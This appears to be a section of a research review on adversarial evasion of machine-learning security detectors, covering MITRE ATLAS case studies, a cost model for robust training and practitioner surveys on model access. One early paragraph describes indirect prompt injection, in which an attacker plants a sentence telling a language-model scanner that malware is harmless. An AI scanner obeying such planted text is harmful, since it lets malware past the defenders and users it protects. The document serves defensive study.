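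An attacker can also optimise without gradients, for example by making random changes, which *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* mentions. In the gradient attack on Gmail's file-type model, testing more candidates per step brought only limited gains, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important bytes. A random search would lack that information and would probably need more tests. Extra tests on a public model take only computing time, but each test on a private model is a query that the defender may notice.

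If the defender uses a language model as a scanner, indirect prompt injection is an even easier option. An attacker can write a sentence telling the scanner that a file is harmless without any special software, so if attackers choose the easiest route, they should try this before optimisation. Finding such a sentence in malware, a software package or an e-mail proves that someone tried it. To learn whether it worked, an investigator has to run the same scanner on the object with and without the sentence and compare the verdicts, because the model might have missed the malware anyway.

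### Cases in the MITRE ATLAS collection

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a collection of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. It began with 13 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) and had 33 in October 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, has since put the total at 57.

Some of the attacks that EC-Council calls "real-world case studies" were demonstrations by researchers, including those on Cylance and Proofpoint. These two revealed weaknesses in products that customers were using, but they did not show that anyone had exploited those weaknesses to do harm.

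Since October 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident |

These labels help separate crime from research, but they apply to techniques, not to individual cases. If one technique covers every way of evading a model, a single phisher who evades a model by blurring a logo is enough for the technique to be labeled "realized", so the label would not be evidence that anyone had used gradients to craft an attack.

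The phishing pages show that even a single case can be hard to classify. Criminals made the pages and a deployed model misclassified them, so this was a malicious incident. But a page with a stretched logo is an adversarial example only if the phisher stretched the logo to confuse the detector, and the screenshot would look the same if the phisher had just been careless.

The number of cases in MITRE ATLAS may be growing because the collection covers a wider subject and has more contributors, so the growth doesn't show that evasion attacks on security detectors are becoming more common. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies contributed more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques. A major aim was to cover language models and AI agents, and the first scenarios for practising attacks included prompt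 injection against company chatbots. The project also made it easier to submit cases.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

If attacks of this kind are rare, a defence can cost more than the damage it prevents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this in a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial. The ordinary model fails on every adversarial input, while the robust one makes errors at the same rate on all inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

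$$z = A\,p$$

For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, $A\,p$ is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. This leaves out training, which can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

In security, a successful attack usually costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs $r$ times as much, the same assumptions give

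$$r\,p\,(A-z) = (1-p)\,z$$

In the Gmail study, adversarial training reduced the file-type model's accuracy from 99% to 97%. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, about 2% of all files would have to be adversarial for the training to be worthwhile. If it did 100 times as much harm, about one file in 5,000 would be enough. Whether to use adversarial training therefore depends heavily on the rate of attacks and the damage each one does, both of which are hard to establish.

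Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies change the surrounding system rather than use robust models. They acknowledge that the balance may differ where attacks are frequent or especially costly, such as in fraud. They assume that the attack rate stays the same whatever the defender does, but attackers may turn to optimisation only after a company has stopped the simpler methods. They also count the robust model's protection in full against every kind of attack, although training a model to resist small pixel changes may do nothing against a phisher who removes the logo.

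### What practitioners report

Early surveys mostly measured how well prepared companies were. According to Raff and colleagues, a 2020 study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others covered 28 companies in 11 industries and found that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The study is useful as history, but it is too small and too old to describe the industry today. A company may also be unwilling to pay for a defence because it lacks skills or money, so its unwillingness doesn't show that it faces little risk.

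Kathrin Grosse, who had led the 2016 attack on an Android malware detector, later studied how much access outsiders have to companies' AI systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues received answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They used an anonymous 43-question questionnaire and recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI professionals. About half of the participants had models in production, and 13.7% worked for cybersecurity companies.

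Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both submit inputs to their model and access the model itself, as a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion. Another 25.1% said outsiders could not submit queries or access the data, model or outputs. A further 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to change inputs blindly or use a transfer attack.

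The number of queries also mattered. The table compares the number of queries participants allowed with the fewest that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries open to outsiders | Participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
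| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Among participants who stated a limit below 100,000 queries, the fewest reported one in the range where most attacks fell. This mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or sets no limit. The rows that allow at least 100 queries add up to about 29% of participants. The attack on phishing detectors by Montaruli and colleagues used about 30 queries per page, so it might fit within many of the lower limits too.

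Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes too powerful an attacker, but that the basic conditions for evasion attacks exist in practice. They called for more work on attacks with fewer than 100 queries and on transfer between models trained on different data. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access. This may be because a company that sells predictions has to let customers submit inputs.

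The results cover AI systems in general, and security products may be easier or harder to attack. An attacker who buys an antivirus product can test files against it on a private computer, perhaps with no practical limit. An intrusion detector, by contrast, normally sends its alerts only to the defender. Grosse and colleagues also note that the features malware detectors use are often secret, which makes an attack harder even with unlimited queries.

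*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Participants with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about adversarial machine learning, with p-values of 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists. A background in machine learning had no statistically significant link to concern, with p-values of 0.056 and 0.101.

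With so few people, the difference between p-values of 0.035 and 0.056 means little. The researchers ran six such tests, and if the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by six to account for this, only the link with privacy education remains significant, at 0.001. In the academic half of the study, students solved security puzzles about poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data, so the study can't show whether industry and academia disagree about evasion attacks.

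### The limits of self-reports

Practitioners can report facts that outsiders can't easily observe, such as who may query a model, whether its parameters are public and how many people work on its security. These reports help researchers judge whether the attacks in a paper could take place. They may be wrong, for instance if an employee doesn't know that a colleague has put the model online. Grosse and colleagues note that they could measure only the access practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

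Grosse and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for their 271 participants. That figure applies to random samples, but these participants chose to take part and came largely from Europe and North America. About a quarter left at least one of the main questions about access unanswered. The percentages include them as a separate group, so the shares among those who answered are higher.

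Reports of attacks are harder to interpret than reports of access. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their systems. This doesn't contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, because an evasion attack can be as simple as a misspelled word in a spam message. Lukas Bieringer and others, quoted by Kakkad and colleagues, found in interviews that practitioners often did not clearly separate attacks on machine learning from other security problems, so a practitioner who reports an attack on an AI system may mean a stolen password.

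Practitioners also can't report attacks they never noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how detectable attacks on their systems would be. The answers were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers left them out of the analysis because they contained too little information. If practitioners can't say how likely they are to notice an attack, we can't work out from their reports how many attacks took place.
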